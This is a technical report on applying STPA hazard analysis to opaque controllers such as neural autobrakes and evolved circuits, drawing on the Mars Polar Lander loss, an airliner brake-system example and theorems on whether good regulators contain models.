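# Hazard analysis with STPA when a component's process model is unknown

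## How STPA works and where the process model enters

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could kill people, wreck equipment or cause another unacceptable loss, preferably before it is built. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. Someone or something has to keep the system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents come from inadequate control. Older methods start from failures. A fault tree, for example, traces a loss back through the failures that could combine to produce it, and engineers can then assign each one a probability. This works well for pumps and valves but less well for software, which does not wear out and can cause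 an accident while running exactly as programmed.

STPA attributes many accidents to a mismatch between the real situation and a controller's process model. The process model is the picture of the situation that the controller acts on. An engineer can usually find it among the variables of a conventional program, but a neural network may have no process model that anyone can read.

### An accident without a broken part

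NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, just before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and never resumed contact. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, traces the probable cause to a few lines of software.

The lander had to cut its descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could make the sensors give a brief false signal. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and set a touchdown flag to TRUE for any leg whose sensor showed contact twice in a row. Nothing reset the flag after the signal passed. At 40 metres, the radar reading allowed the software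 to act on the flags. The software first checked for sensors stuck in the "contact" position, found none, accepted the old flag and shut the engines down. JPL estimated that the lander then fell and hit the surface at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

The lander sent no data during the descent, so nothing from the flight confirms this, and the evidence comes from tests. The board had two leg deployments run at Martian temperatures on the lander intended for the 2001 mission. In both, at least one leg gave a false signal that lasted long enough to trigger the shutdown.

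*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of workshop slides, uses the case to argue that every component performed as designed and none failed. This slightly oversimplifies what happened. The system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but JPL found that engineers left this restriction out when they transferred the requirements to the software specification. Nothing broke and the software met its own specification, but it did not do what the system's designers had asked for. Older methods had also partly anticipated the event. A fault tree that JPL drew up before the landing listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured the reviewers.

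Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more. They are STPA's developers, and they cite only workshop presentations as support.

### Controllers, control algorithms and process models

A controller is a person, program or device that chooses control actions, which are commands meant to affect a controlled process. The controller may receive feedback about the result. The controlled process may itself be a controller. For example, a pilot controls an autopilot, which controls the elevators.

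STPA distinguishes a controller's process model from its control algorithm. The process model is what Leveson and Thomas call the controller's "internal beliefs" about the process and its surroundings. The control algorithm uses the process model and other inputs to determine control actions. A human controller literally has beliefs, and the process model is then usually called a mental model. For software, "beliefs" is shorthand for stored values that the rest of the code relies on, such as the lander's touchdown flag. In Thomas's account of the lander's loss, feedback indicated a touchdown while the craft was still in the air, so the process model became "on the ground". The control algorithm responded correctly to that model, and its command destroyed the lander.

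A process model can be a labelled variable such as "aircraft has landed", but it can also be implicit in a controller's settings. Many industrial controllers compute a correction from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, each multiplied by a fixed number. Leveson and Thomas count those three numbers as beliefs about how the process behaves, since a wrong value amounts to a wrong assumption about the dynamics of the process.

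### Step 1: losses and hazards

The Handbook's running example is the brake system control unit (BSCU) of an airliner, a computer that operates the wheel brakes. Once the crew arms the autobrake function, the BSCU brakes automatically after touchdown or when the crew abandons a takeoff.

The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that the stakeholders refuse to accept, such as death, injury or damage to the aircraft. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. One example is "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". Under it, Leveson and Thomas list the narrower hazard H-4.1, which is insufficient deceleration upon landing, in a rejected takeoff or during taxiing.

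"Brake failure" is not a hazard in STPA because it names a component and a cause. An analyst who starts there tends to overlook the ways an aircraft can fail to slow down even when its brakes work. Bad weather is not a hazard either, because the designers can't control it. The analyst restates each hazard as a constraint, such as "the aircraft must decelerate within X seconds of landing at a rate of at least Y", and the designers fill in the figures. The process model plays no part at this stage because nobody has yet decided that there will be a controller.

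### Step 2: the control structure

Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The flight crew is at the top, the BSCU is beneath it, and the physical wheel brakes are at the bottom. Downward arrows represent possible control actions, and upward arrows represent possible feedback. Drawing a control action does not imply that it will be carried out.

The analyst then derives each controller's responsibilities from the constraints. The crew decides when braking is needed, configures the BSCU, monitors it, and switches it off and brakes by hand if it malfunctions. The BSCU has three responsibilities. The process model first appears when the analyst asks, for each of these, what the BSCU would have to know to meet it, and then what feedback could supply that knowledge. Leveson and Thomas answer these questions as follows.

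| Responsibility of the BSCU | Process model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes when the crew asks | Crew is requesting braking | Brake pedal applied |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid (anti-skid) | Aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds; inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's motion |
| Brake automatically on landing or rejected takeoff (autobrake) | Aircraft has landed; takeoff is rejected | Weight on wheels; throttle lever angle |

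The reasoning runs from left to right. Anti-skid braking requires information that the aircraft is skidding. A skid shows up as a difference between wheel speed and the aircraft's motion, so the design needs wheel speed sensors. An analyst can fill in the middle column without looking inside a BSCU, even before any of the controller's code exists, and may discover in doing so that the planned design lacks a sensor it needs.

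### Step 3: unsafe control actions

Once the commands are on the diagram, the analyst asks under what circumstances each one would lead to a hazard and lists these cases as unsafe control actions (UCAs). A command can be unsafe in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas give examples of each for the autobrake's Brake command.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: the autobrake does not command braking during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it |
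| Given | UCA-2: the autobrake commands braking during a normal takeoff |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | UCA-3: the autobrake commands braking too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | UCA-4: the autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The second example is dangerous mainly because of V1, the takeoff speed above which the crew should no longer try to stop on the runway. Braking above V1 may leave the aircraft too slow to take off and without enough runway left to stop.

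The Handbook calls the four categories provably complete, but an analyst can still miss a circumstance within one of them, such as a bounced landing or an aborted approach. The step also deliberately ignores safeguards. UCA-1 stays on the list even if the pilots can brake by hand, because the analysis assumes the worst case, in which they may react too late. The analyst then inverts each entry into a constraint on the controller. For example, the autobrake must command braking during the landing roll whenever the crew has armed it.

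Every entry needs a context, the part that begins with "during" or "when", since a Brake command is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. Leveson and Thomas accept "The autobrake commands braking during a normal takeoff" but reject "The autobrake commands braking when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because the context must state the real condition that makes the command dangerous, whatever the controller believes. A false belief is one possible cause of the unsafe command, and STPA deals with causes in the next step, so it deliberately leaves the process model out of this one. The list describes behaviour as an outside observer would see it, so analysts can write it even for a controller whose internals nobody can inspect.

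### Step 4: loss scenarios

The last step identifies loss scenarios, which describe the causes of hazards. In some scenarios, these causes lead to an unsafe control action, which then leads to the hazard. Other scenarios lead to a hazard without an unsafe control action. For example, the BSCU commands braking correctly, but an earlier command has switched the wheel brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU.

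Where the command itself is unsafe, Leveson and Thomas look for the reason in four places. The controller may physically fail or lose power. Its control algorithm may be flawed, for instance so slow that the Brake command comes late. Another controller may have sent it an unsafe instruction. Or its process model may be wrong, and for that the Handbook lists four causes:

- the controller receives incorrect feedback
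- it receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it
- feedback arrives late or never
- the design does not provide the necessary feedback at all

In one complete scenario for UCA-1, the crew has armed the autobrake and the aircraft has begun its landing roll. (The number follows Leveson and Thomas's table of unsafe actions; they label the same action UCA-2 in their scenarios.) The autobrake does not command braking because its process model still shows the aircraft as airborne. No touchdown indication has arrived to correct the model, because the runway is wet and the wheels are hydroplaning, sliding on a film of water without spinning up to the speed that would signal a landing. The aircraft therefore decelerates too little, which is hazard H-4.1.

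Leveson and Thomas first present this scenario only up to the missing touchdown indication and mark it as unfinished, because nobody can prevent it until the analyst knows why the indication might be missing. Besides hydroplaning, they suggest filtering that delays the wheel speed signal, a crosswind landing that produces conflicting air and ground indications, and sensor failure. They describe an accident similar to the crosswind case, involving a Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012. A soft touchdown in a crosswind left the weight-on-wheels switches inactive, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, applied high engine power and drove the aircraft forwards into an embankment.

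The same unsafe action can result from a different error in the process model. During anti-skid braking, the wheels may lock briefly, and the sensors then correctly report a speed of zero. If the BSCU interprets zero as meaning that the aircraft has stopped, it will stop braking. In both scenarios the crew sees an armed autobrake that is not braking, but the first requires another way of detecting touchdown and the second requires a better rule for interpreting zero wheel speed. The process model's most valuable contribution to STPA is that it lets engineers determine which of several possible repairs would work.

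### The model a controller needs and the model it has

Leveson and Thomas use "process model" in two senses. In step 2, it is the analyst's list of what a controller would have to know to meet its responsibilities. In step 4, it is whatever the built controller actually relies on, which may be wrong. This report calls the first the required process model and the second the actual process model, though neither label appears in the Handbook.

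The lander's required process model was "the lander is standing on the surface". Its actual process model was a flag that meant "at some point since monitoring began, this leg has reported contact twice in a row". The two match on a descent without any jolt, but they differed after the jolt, and JPL could say precisely how because its engineers had the code. The team preparing the 2001 lander fixed the flaw by adding one line that resets the flag on each pass.

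An analyst who applies STPA early in development has no code to consult and must rely on supposition in step 4. Leveson and Thomas ask which beliefs could lead to the unsafe action, including beliefs about present, past and predicted states, the condition of the sensors and the behaviour of other controllers. With ordinary software, someone eventually writes the BSCU's code, and a reviewer can then find the variable that stands for "aircraft has landed" and check how the program sets it. If the BSCU is instead a trained neural network with the same inputs and the same Brake command, its required process model is still the one in the table above, because that model came from the BSCU's responsibilities. Its actual process model, if it has one, is spread over numerical weights that no programmer assigned a meaning to.

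## Whether an opaque design is a controller with a process model

Calling an opaque design "a controller with an unknown process model" assumes that the design is a controller and that it contains a process model. Either assumption can be wrong. A metal bracket shaped by an optimisation program may be as hard to explain as a neural network, but it gives no commands and has no process model. A neural network that does give commands may react directly to its sensor readings, without keeping any model of the process it controls.

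### What counts as a controller

In STPA, a component is a controller if it chooses control actions for something else. A simple test is whether it could have sent a different command under different circumstances. The BSCU passes because it brakes in some situations and not in others. An industrial controller that multiplies an error by fixed numbers also passes, so choosing doesn't require deliberation.

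Most controllers receive feedback, but a component can be a controller without it. A timer that waters a field at six every morning controls the sprinklers but gets no information about the soil. Leveson and Thomas expect control diagrams to reveal controllers like this, which lack the feedback they need to choose safe actions, and they treat the missing feedback as a design flaw. Without feedback, the timer's process model can't change with the weather. Its assumption that the field is dry at six comes from whoever set it.

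A neural autopilot is clearly a controller, since it reads the aircraft's attitude, speed and altitude and commands the control surfaces. Like a conventional autopilot, it is also a controlled process, because the crew engages it, gives it targets and can switch it off. This second role is useful to an analyst because people can place limits on a component even when they don't understand its choices.

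Suppose a search program tries thousands of circuit layouts and keeps the one that best stops the wheels from skidding. Nobody can say what each part of that circuit does, but it still goes where a hand-designed anti-skid controller would go on the diagram. Its place depends on its inputs, outputs and responsibilities, which an analyst can state without understanding the layout. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to label a controller by its role ("Autobrake Controller") and not by its hardware ("Single Board Computer"), and the diagram leaves out the physical form of the signals.

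Some components, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens when the pressure in a tank exceeds a threshold, are borderline cases. An analyst could draw the valve as a controller acting on the tank or include it in the tank. Leveson and Thomas leave such choices open by describing a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives. It helps to ask whether a wrong response could come from a wrong assumption about the tank. A valve jammed by corrosion has failed physically, but one whose spring was set for a different tank has something closer to an incorrect process model. Treating the valve as a controller brings that error into the analysis.

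### Parts that give no commands

Suppose an optimisation program designed the bracket that holds one of the BSCU's wheel speed sensors, minimising its weight for a given strength. The bracket may have struts and holes that no engineer can individually justify. The same can happen with an antenna or a radio-frequency filter if a program chose its metal pattern. These parts respond to forces and currents, but they don't send commands. The bracket is part of the aircraft's structure, and an antenna in a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, is part of a sensor.

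Engineers may not know how these parts respond physically, such as the frequency at which the bracket resonates or how the antenna behaves when covered in ice. They can measure these responses by putting the bracket on a vibration table and the antenna in a test chamber, and attributing beliefs to the parts would not improve the measurements. "Unknown process model" is therefore the wrong description of this gap in the engineers' knowledge.

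Leveson and Thomas give the physical wheel brakes the responsibility of slowing the wheels on command, but they list no process model for them. An analyst can likewise require the bracket to hold the sensor steady to within some tolerance without listing a process model for the bracket.

A passive part can still make another component's process model wrong. If the bracket resonates while the anti-skid function pulses the brakes, the shaking may make the sensor report that a locked wheel is turning. The BSCU then does not release pressure because its process model shows no skid. STPA covers incorrect feedback like this in step 4. Maintenance staff may also have false beliefs about a part whose shape nobody can explain.

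STPA offers less help with other effects of an odd shape. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical or geometric relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. If the bracket expands when hot and rubs against a hydraulic line, no arrow on the diagram represents the contact, so nothing in steps 2 and 3 prompts the analyst to look for it. Engineers have to find such problems through structural and electromagnetic analysis. This limitation probably matters more when a machine designed the shape, because engineers often guess which interactions to check from what each feature is for, and here they may not know.

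The classification changes if the part becomes adjustable. When a program sets switches in an antenna in response to the signal, the program is a controller and the antenna is its controlled process. The program may then have a process model, although the antenna still has none.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a component that chooses control actions must contain a model of what it controls, at least if it is both successful and simple. If the claim in their title is true, every good controller has a process model, and the only thing an analyst might not know is what that model contains.

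In their set-up, disturbances affect a system S, a regulator R responds, and S and R together determine an outcome Z by a fixed rule. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The wind and the bird's angle of flight are disturbances, the motion of the bird and gun belongs to the system, and the regulator is in the hunter's brain.

Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcome varies, using entropy:

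H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given system state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r1, which leads to outcome z1, and sometimes takes action r2, which leads to a different outcome z2. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, lowers the outcome entropy H(Z). For example, with only two outcomes, moving from 50/50 to 60/40 reduces it from 1 bit to about 0.97. The regulator therefore wasn't optimal. So in any given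 state, all the actions an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. Using just one of those actions in each state leaves H(Z) unchanged and makes the action a function of the state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators could be equally successful without being models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". They concluded from their theorem that designers of regulators must build models, and that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

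### What the theorem leaves out

The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title claims. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a "model" in the theorem is only a rule that fixes the action for each state. A regulator that receives the state and passes it on unchanged would qualify. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a regulator that takes the same action in every state would also qualify. By this definition, an autobrake that always brakes would count as a model of the aircraft. In *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a reader of Wentworth's post calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

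The more serious problem for STPA is that the proof gives the regulator the state of the system directly. Many STPA scenarios involve controllers that receive misleading sensor readings. For example, when an aircraft hydroplanes on landing, its wheel speeds don't show that it has landed. The 1970 theorem can't describe this case because it assumes the regulator's input includes the aircraft's true state.

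A controller can minimize entropy and still be unsafe. If the possible outcomes are "stops on the runway" and "overruns", a controller that makes every aircraft overrun has zero outcome entropy and counts as optimal. Wentworth avoids this by replacing entropy with expected utility, which depends on how desirable the outcomes are.

He then repairs the theorem in two stages. First, he gives the regulator only sensor data. The best action then depends only on the probabilities that the data imply for each possible state. An optimal regulator without needless variation therefore behaves as if it estimated the state and acted on the estimate. But it may get the same result in some other way, so this does not show what is inside it.

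The second stage does reach the inside. The regulator receives some data, stores something, receives more data and then acts. Wentworth shows that it must store a model if four conditions hold:

- it makes optimal decisions
- information arrives at different times, so that it has to keep some until it acts
- storage is costly, so it keeps the minimum that still allows optimal decisions
- the later information can present it with many different decision problems, enough that any two different sets of probabilities about the state call for different actions in at least one of them

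If two early observations imply different probabilities, some later problem will require different actions, so the regulator has to store something different for each. If they imply the same probabilities, the same actions work for both in every later problem, so storing them differently would waste memory. The stored information therefore matches the probabilities one to one, although the regulator may encode them in any form.

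A value that software stores and acts on later, such as the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown flag, comes closest to a process model in STPA's sense. But the good regulator theorem covers only optimal regulators, and the lander was far from optimal.

An autobrake doesn't satisfy the other conditions very well. Later information, such as whether the crew has pressed the pedal, presents it with only a few decision problems, so it never needs a full set of probabilities about the runway, the tyres and the aircraft's weight. If the autobrake is a neural network with spare memory, it also need not store only the minimum. It may keep a great deal that is irrelevant to braking, or only a crude cue that happened to work in training.

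### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, obtained a stronger result by requiring competence at many tasks instead of optimal performance at one. Their agent is given a goal to achieve. A simple goal might be to reach a given state eventually or at the next step. A harder one is a sequence of simple goals, or a set of alternatives of which the agent needs to achieve only one. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

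They assume that the agent achieves every goal up to depth n with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. It then follows that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. If P is the true probability of a given transition, the error of the reconstruction is at most

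√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The reconstruction offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. In a braking version, the agent must pulse the brakes in 20 separate skids, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, that the wheels regain grip at most k times or that they regain it more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely alternative, so it chooses "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. The value of k at which it switches gives a rough estimate of how often pulsing restores grip. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates a similar procedure with a true probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2. The switch occurs at 6, for an estimate of 0.30, though it could also have occurred at 5 or 7.

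Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The reconstructed probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests the result doesn't require an agent to be competent at every goal, at least in small artificial environments.

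The result does not cover short-sighted agents. If every goal has to be achieved immediately after the first action, an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent like this that is optimal whatever the probabilities are. An anti-skid function that only picks the brake pressure likely to restore grip in the next instant resembles this agent.

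The BSCU isn't the kind of agent that the theorem describes, because it has a fixed job with a few settings. Nobody can instruct it, for example, to let the wheels skid seven times out of twenty. A neural autopilot that follows varied instructions, such as flying to one point, then to another, then landing, is much closer to that kind of agent.

Even so, the theorem assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. No sequence of actions leads back from a wrecked aircraft, so an environment that includes a crash violates the assumption. An analyst could leave the crash out, but the theorem would then guarantee nothing about the transitions that lead to one. It also assumes a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, but those probabilities change as brakes wear and runways get wet.

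Rare events cause a further difficulty. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the maximum error is about 0.1 for a transition that happens half the time. For one that happens one time in a hundred, it is about 0.02, which is twice the probability. The agent could therefore act as though the event never happened and still meet the competence requirement. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of that probability requires a depth of about 22,000. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a limited horizon need not learn low-probability transitions. Hazard analysis is largely about such events, for example a wet runway combined with a crosswind and a soft touchdown.

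Cifuentes removes two of the original assumptions, that the agent sees the full state of the environment and that it never acts at random. His version requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate reconstruction. For agents that never act at random, he also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then falls faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

In the proof for partly hidden environments, the optimal agent moves at random after its first action, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach any state it needs. Cifuentes warns that the result may fail if the agent also has to act quickly, as it must after an aircraft touches down. His goals refer to the true states, not the agent's observations, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying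 world at all.

A hazard analyst using STPA wants to know where the controller's beliefs differ from the truth, but these theorems recover the true dynamics of the environment from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues do not claim to recover the beliefs that the agent uses, or to show that it plans with a model. They do offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model, mistakes included, if its behaviour is consistent with that model. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't help to decide whether it has one.

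### Beliefs that an observer supplies

An analyst could also attribute beliefs to the controller from its behaviour instead of looking for a model inside it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove that in deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, this is always possible for a controller that does its job, including one that can't fully observe its environment.

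Virgo and colleagues define success with a set of acceptable combinations of controller state and environment state. A controller is a good regulator if there is a group of these combinations that the system never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then interpret each controller state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur with it in this group. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive, much as those of a person reasoning about the evidence would.

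For example, a simplified autobrake might have two internal states, "waiting" and "braking", while the aircraft can be airborne, rolling or stopped. In a normal landing, the autobrake is waiting while the aircraft is airborne, braking while it rolls, and waiting again once it stops. So "braking" means "the aircraft is rolling", and "waiting" means "the aircraft is not rolling". If the wheels hydroplane at touchdown, the autobrake stays in "waiting" while the aircraft rolls down the runway, and an observer can say that it falsely believes the aircraft isn't rolling.

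This contains less information than the process model that STPA needs, although it looks similar. An autobrake that mistakes locked wheels for a stopped aircraft will also return to "waiting" too early. Its attributed belief is the same as in the hydroplaning case, "the aircraft is not rolling", but the two problems need different repairs. Attributing this belief only restates that the autobrake isn't braking when it should. A more complex controller might have different internal states in the two cases, but the analyst would have to find out what those states are.

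The theorem also assumes a controller that works. As long as the system stays within the normal combinations, the attributed beliefs are true, because the observer derived them from those combinations. A false belief can arise only after the system leaves the normal combinations, and the theorem doesn't predict when that will happen.

Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the attributed models are trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, that the door is in one of its acceptable positions. The bracket is like the doorstop in this respect. At the other extreme is a detective, whose knowledge changes with every clue, and they expect many interesting systems to lie in between. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that different observers can attribute different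 beliefs to the same controller.

### Unknown, implicit or absent

None of these theorems shows that every controller has an internal process model. The description "unknown process model" may therefore not suit a given controller, but an analyst can often tell whether it does from the controller's behavior.

The bracket and the antenna have no process model. Instead of asking about beliefs, the analyst should ask how each part responds physically, and look for any controller that depends on the part for feedback or for carrying out its commands.

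A simple feedback controller has at most an implicit process model. Its fixed gains suit a process that responds in a particular way, but none of them represents whether the aircraft has landed. The evolved anti-skid circuit may be similar. If the search program tested its candidates only on dry runways, the selected circuit may be tuned to dry-runway friction without containing anything that represents friction. An analyst can still measure which conditions the circuit's responses suit, but the question of what friction it estimates at a given moment may have no answer.

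The neural autobrake is harder to classify, but its use of past information offers a clue. Suppose its only input is wheel speed. The reading is zero both when the aircraft has stopped and when it is skidding on locked wheels, so a network that uses only the present reading must respond the same way in both cases. If the network reliably keeps control of the brakes during the skid and releases them once the aircraft has stopped, it must retain something from earlier readings that distinguishes the two. It then has an internal record whose content nobody has identified, and "unknown process model" is an accurate description. The record may be cruder than the required process model. It might only track how long ago the wheels last turned, which would fail on a long patch of ice.

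A network with no memory can't retain information about the past. It might still combine its present inputs into an internal quantity that represents something like "the aircraft has landed", or it might map sensor readings directly to brake commands. Its behaviour alone may not show which it does, in which case researchers would have to examine its internals.

The case for an unknown process model is strongest for the neural autopilot. Flying varied routes in changing conditions requires it to keep track of things it can't currently sense, and the work of Richens and colleagues makes it plausible that training also gives it some knowledge of how the aircraft responds. That knowledge is probably better for common situations than for rare ones.

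In doubtful cases, it is safer to assume that a controller has a process model with unknown contents. If that assumption is wrong, the analyst will have spent time on errors in a process model that doesn't exist. Wrongly assuming there is no process model would leave out every scenario in which the controller commands the wrong action because its process model doesn't match the situation.

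## Losses, control structure and unsafe actions when the controller is opaque

Suppose a neural network trained in a simulator to slow an aircraft after touchdown replaces the autobrake function of the BSCU. The first three steps of STPA require little knowledge of a controller's process model, so most of the earlier analysis still applies. Problems arise where the network has effects, inputs or outputs that the analyst doesn't know about.

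### Step 1: the same hazards, with less certain detail

The analyst can copy the losses and hazards unchanged from the conventional analysis, because none of them names a component. For example, an aircraft that doesn't slow down enough after landing is in the same danger regardless of what computed its brake command.

Researchers who adapted STPA to learned controllers still began by defining losses and hazards. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) analyses a drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by numerical rewards. Its hazards include flying too close to obstacles and missing the destination, and none is defined in terms of the drone's neural network. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) studies a learned controller that brakes a car in an emergency. Its losses are damage to the car, damage to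 its surroundings and human injury.

The analyst may then divide a broad hazard into narrower ones by asking what has to be controlled to prevent it. For the hazard of an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground, Leveson and Thomas name deceleration, acceleration and steering, and derive ten narrower hazards from them. These include insufficient deceleration (H-4.1), uneven deceleration that turns the aircraft towards other objects (H-4.2) and deceleration after V1 during takeoff (H-4.3).

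The analyst has to know what physical effects a component can have. The purpose of a learned autobrake is a poor guide to these effects, because training may produce behaviour that nobody intended. It is safer to ask what the brakes could do to the aircraft under the worst possible sequence of commands. If separate valves feed the left and right brakes, the autobrake can turn the aircraft, even though its designers only meant it for stopping. If the valves respond quickly, it can also pulse the brakes at a frequency that shakes the landing gear, which could damage the airframe.

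The valves limit what the network can do, so the analyst can finish this list without understanding the network. A part that affects its surroundings in other ways has no such limit. An evolved circuit, for instance, might heat up or emit radio interference, which engineers would have to measure. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider adding a hazard if they find an unsafe action that matches no listed hazard, but this only helps if someone thinks of the effect.

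### Step 2: drawing the learned controller

Leveson and Thomas require at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process before identifying unsafe actions. The learned autobrake meets this requirement because the crew still arms and disarms it, and it still sends a Brake command towards the wheels.

Analysts usually draw a learned component as a single box. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and in every one the smallest unit on the diagram was a whole component. They consider this a weakness, because the cause of a failure may lie in one layer of the network. A single box is still enough for drawing commands and feedback, which cross its edge.

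Designers can make the analysis easier by having the opaque network replace less of the BSCU. Leveson and Thomas divide the BSCU into a hydraulic controller and an autobrake controller, which outputs the Brake command. If the network replaces only the autobrake controller, this command still travels on a wire where engineers can record it. If one network replaces the whole BSCU, it outputs only valve commands, and the Brake command no longer exists as a separate signal.

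The analyst can also draw the intended inputs, such as weight on wheels and throttle lever angle. If the network runs on an ordinary digital computer, the program passes it a fixed list of numbers, so the diagram can include every input signal. But a signal may carry more information than its label suggests. Wheel speed readings, for example, can contain traces of a grooved runway or a worn bearing. If those traces happened to correlate with good braking during training, the network's output may depend on them.

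### Inputs that nobody drew

When a search program designs a physical circuit, some of the circuit's inputs may not come through a wire. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a case from the University of Sussex. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections a computer can reconfigure. The algorithm repeatedly copies the better designs in a population, with random changes.

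The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells, with no clock or external timing components. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm began with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure those cells. It loaded each setting into the real chip and scored the resulting circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The score did not depend on how a circuit worked. By around generation 4,100 the last visible faults had disappeared, and the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

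Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every connection that could lead to the output, which left only about half of the cells and wires. Next he fixed as many cells as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour, and only 32 cells remained. Some of these had no connecting path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work worse. One cell's output was not connected to anything, but fixing that cell severely disrupted the circuit, although two working connections did pass through it. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

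An analyst would have drawn this circuit as a box with a tone going in and a voltage coming out, leaving out the chip's temperature, which also affected the output. The circuit worked perfectly within about 5°C of the 31.2°C at which it evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, one of the two tones no longer produced a steady output. The circuit's score fell by about 7% when he loaded the same design into another part of the same chip.

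*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports an even stranger input, radio signals from nearby computers. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches to try to make a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily alternating signal, without capacitors to set the timing. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but scored well because they amplified the radio signals, with the circuit board's metal tracks acting as an aerial.

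The scoring made this possible. Oscillation rarely arises by chance in a network of transistors, so the experimenters also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. The radio signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to score well.

Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody had considered part of the design. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because it provided an electrical path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when a nearby soldering iron lost its mains connection. They started again when the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if it set the switches in the same order as before. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of evolution may exploit any physical property that can influence the circuit.

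The same could happen to the evolved anti-skid circuit if the search took place on a test rig. The circuit might come to depend on electrical noise from the rig's hydraulic pump, pass every test there and then behave differently on an aircraft. An analyst who had drawn only the wheel speeds and the inertial reference unit as inputs would have no reason to ask about the pump.

Thompson, Bird and Layzell had deliberately removed the restrictions that engineers normally place on circuits, such as dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts interact and often using a clock to keep them in step. A neural network on a standard processor benefits from these restrictions, so its output is much less likely to depend on a soldering iron. Bird and Layzell point out that restricting evolution makes the circuits easier to understand but gives up the possible advantages of unconventional designs.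 For a safety-critical part, that trade-off is probably worth making.

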